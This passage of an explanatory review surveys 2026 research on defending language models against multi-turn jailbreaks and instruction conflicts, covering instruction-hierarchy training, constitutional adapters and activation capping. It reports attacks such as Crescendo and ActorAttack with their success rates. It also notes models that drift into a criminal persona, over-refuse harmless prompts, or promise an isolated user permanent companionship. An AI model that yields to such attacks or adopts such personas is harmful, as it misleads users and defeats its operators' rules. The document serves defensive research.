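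The training tasks used simple rules of this kind, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model, with its safety training removed, wrote messages intended to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It could test each message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise it before submitting a final one. A short program then checked whether GPT-5-Mini had kept the rule, so there was no judge to fool. Some tasks gave GPT-5-Mini a password labeled as not confidential, so refusing to reveal it counted as a failure.

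Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The most relevant results come from OpenAI's own collection of multi-turn conversations, which people had written to attack earlier models:

| Conflict in a multi-turn conversation | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System and user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer and user | 83% | 95% |
| System and developer | 86% | 86% |

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, usually splitting a $510 bounty among those who succeeded at each task. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, despite making more attempts on the trained one (about 52 per task instead of 33). Having a second copy of the model check each reply lowered the trained model's rate to 7.1%. These tasks came from the same set of rules as the training, so they are closer to the codeword than to a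 request for help with a cyberattack.

The trained model kept its scores in science and mathematics, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how much users would like its style fell from 46% to 40%. Without the tasks that penalised refusal, a score for helpfulness on sensitive requests dropped from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Training also changed how well reminders worked. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little loss of ability. On the trained model, small gains in robustness from such measures came with a larger loss of ability, and some measures made the model less robust. A developer who adds reminders to every turn should therefore test them again after changing models.

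Other researchers are training models on a wider range of conflicts. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) points out that existing training sets lack cases where two sources want the model to do different tasks, such as a shop that wants it to give plant advice and a customer who wants a poem. The paper adds 9,544 such cases to the training of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B, and tests whether this also helps the models handle other conflicts, including instructions injected into tool results.

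Ranking instructions still does little about a false answer in the conversation history, because the answer isn't an instruction. A model can also identify which instruction takes priority and later fail to follow it.

### Instructions that fade as a conversation grows

Models lose track of instructions even when nobody attacks them. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models keep to a user's requirements over long conversations. As the conversation grew, accuracy fell by more than 11% with one requirement and by more than 40% with several at once.

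*IHDec* (2026) tested models that add a learned signal to each token to mark which role it came from. These models followed the ranking less well in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges, and worst when the user contradicted the system message twice. The paper attributes this to earlier turns that already show the model answering in the user's preferred format, which weakens the signal from the system message. If that is right, the model's own replies can poison the context of a genuine conversation, because each concession becomes an example for the next reply.

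Much of the training data doesn't address this. *HIPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make models follow the system prompt, but its 1,800 training examples each pair one system prompt with one user prompt. It compares its method with Split-Softmax, a 2024 technique that needs no training and shifts attention back to the system prompt as the model writes each reply. In the shop, Split-Softmax would counter the dilution of the codeword rule, but it would also give more weight to anything false that the software had copied into the system message, such as a saved note that the customer is the manager.

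The problem is also hard to measure. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) kept its tests to short, controlled conflicts because a lower score over 50 turns might come from the conflict, the length, a harder task or the effects of an earlier mistake. The paper calls for a separate study of multi-turn conflicts.

### A defence that acts at every token

The system prompt is at the start of the context, so every new message puts more text between it and the reply. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tried moving the defence out of the context and into the model's calculations, where the amount of text in between shouldn't matter.

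They used Claude Opus 5 to write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave. Most were stories about an AI acting well under pressure, and the rest were conversations in which an assistant advises on a dilemma. None contained a jailbreak or a harmful request. They then trained a small add-on to predict this text, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

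One version of the add-on changes the activations at each layer:

h ← h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

- **h** is the activation at one token.
- **v** is a learned direction that the add-on pushes towards.
- **w** and **b** are learned numbers that decide how hard to push at this token.
- **ReLU** turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone.
- **α** is an overall strength that the operator can change. It has nothing to do with the exponent of the power law.

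The add-on adds half of v if w·h + b is 0.5 and α is 1, and nothing if w·h + b is −2. The other version instead makes a small change to the weights, which also affects every token.

Training on any new text, even harmless text, can weaken a model's refusals. Lowet and Kurzeja therefore trained a second add-on on documents with no ethical content, about careful work such as gardening and repairs. This add-on alone generally made the model easier to jailbreak. Subtracting it from the first add-on removes what the two have in common, such as the style of the documents. They call the result a constitutional adapter.

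To test the effect of length, the researchers put up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book about horses between Qwen3.5-4B's system prompt and a jailbreak. With no padding, both a safety prompt and a summary of the constitution helped the model resist. The benefit shrank as the padding grew, until the model did worse with a system prompt than without one. The adapters worked at every length, as did simply adding the refusal direction at every token.

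Fading attention explains how a prompt's benefit could shrink to nothing, but not why having a prompt would be worse than having none, and the paper offers no reason for this. The test used only two templates of one jailbreak, because padding had a large effect on the other jailbreaks even with no defence. The undefended model also didn't get steadily weaker as padding increased. It resisted 44.8% of attacks with no padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with 65,536.

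Acting on the model's internal state at every token wasn't enough to stop multi-turn attacks. The table gives approximate success rates on the same model, and the adapters' rates are averages over three training runs. ActorAttack approaches the harmful subject through people and things connected with it.

| Defence | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Safety system prompt | 96.0% | 90.1% |
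| System prompt summarising the constitution | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| Refusal direction added at every token | 90.9% | 88.1% |
| Adapter that changes the weights | 75.3% | 58.8% |
| Adapter that changes the activations | 83.9% | 51.0% |

The adapters did much better than the refusal direction, so what a defence adds to the model's internal state matters, as well as where it adds it. Crescendo still succeeded against the better adapter three times out of four. The results also varied between training runs. One activation adapter lowered Crescendo's success rate by 3.5 points, while another, trained the same way, lowered it by 28.2.

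At this strength, the adapters raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points. They also made it worse at coding and using tools, though it did about as well on knowledge and mathematics. An operator can lower α to reduce these side effects, or raise it only in conversations that a detector has flagged, which would be less drastic than ending them.

Three other small models gave broadly similar but weaker and less consistent results. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test models above 8 billion parameters or attackers who could see the adapter and design an attack around it.

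### Keeping the model in its usual persona

Ackerman and Panickssery had also tried changing activations, by adding directions meant to help the model tell its own text from a user's, but every version either did nothing or disrupted ordinary conversation as well. Lu and colleagues had more success with a gentler method, which changes activations only when they move outside a normal range. Anthropic describes their research as part of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows programmes.

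The method uses the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the other characters it can play. To measure drift, Lu and colleagues averaged the model's activations over each reply and calculated how far along the axis the average lay. They did this for conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user.

The drift in emotional and philosophical conversations may be less gradual than it looks. The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would lie on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it would move from the previous reply. The model's position therefore seems to depend mostly on what the user has just said. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B began in the role of a criminal information broker. After the user asked enough ordinary how-to questions, it returned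 to its usual range and refused the next harmful request about half the time.

To stop the model leaving that range, they changed the activations like this:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ (tau) is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5 and v has a length of 1. At position 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the activation to position 5. At position 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change. Although the method is called activation capping, it sets a lower limit on how much the model resembles its default assistant.

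Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in a large sample of replies, which was close to the assistant's average. Capping one layer wasn't enough, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

On 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with a persona likely to answer it, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall, and some rose slightly. Without capping, these prompts worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of roughly 26 to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, so the gain on new prompts could be smaller.

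They also replayed a few long conversations with capping. In one, a user had become increasingly isolated and attached to the model. The original Qwen's responses included a promise to be the user's companion forever, while the capped version's included a suggestion of contact with other people. This is some of the only evidence on a defence for long conversations with no attacker, but it comes from a handful of examples with simulated users.

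Capping should work best when an attack depends on a persona. The pond-bird conversation doesn't depend on one. Lu and colleagues didn't test capping on Crescendo or many-shot attacks, and they tested it only on open models without reasoning, so its effect on the leading commercial models is unknown.

### Who can use these methods

| Method | Who can apply it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on many-shot attacks | Anyone who can train the model's weights | About 4,000 examples and one pass of training on an 8-billion-parameter model |
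| Stripping role labels | Whoever runs the software that passes messages to the model | A text filter |
| Training on ranked instructions | Usually the model's developer | Reinforcement learning, with a second model writing new attacks throughout |
| Constitutional adapter | Whoever runs the model | Two sets of about 18,000 documents, and under half a million added parameters on a 4-billion-parameter model |
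| Activation capping | Whoever runs the model | Recorded replies from hundreds of characters, tests to choose the layers, and a small extra calculation for every token |

A garden shop that uses a closed model through an API can strip role labels from its customers' messages, but it depends on the provider for methods that change activations. If the shop runs an open model on its own server, it can use any of these methods, and its customers can't switch them off. Someone who downloads the same model to misuse it can leave out the adapter and the capping, and can undo the safety training with more fine-tuning.
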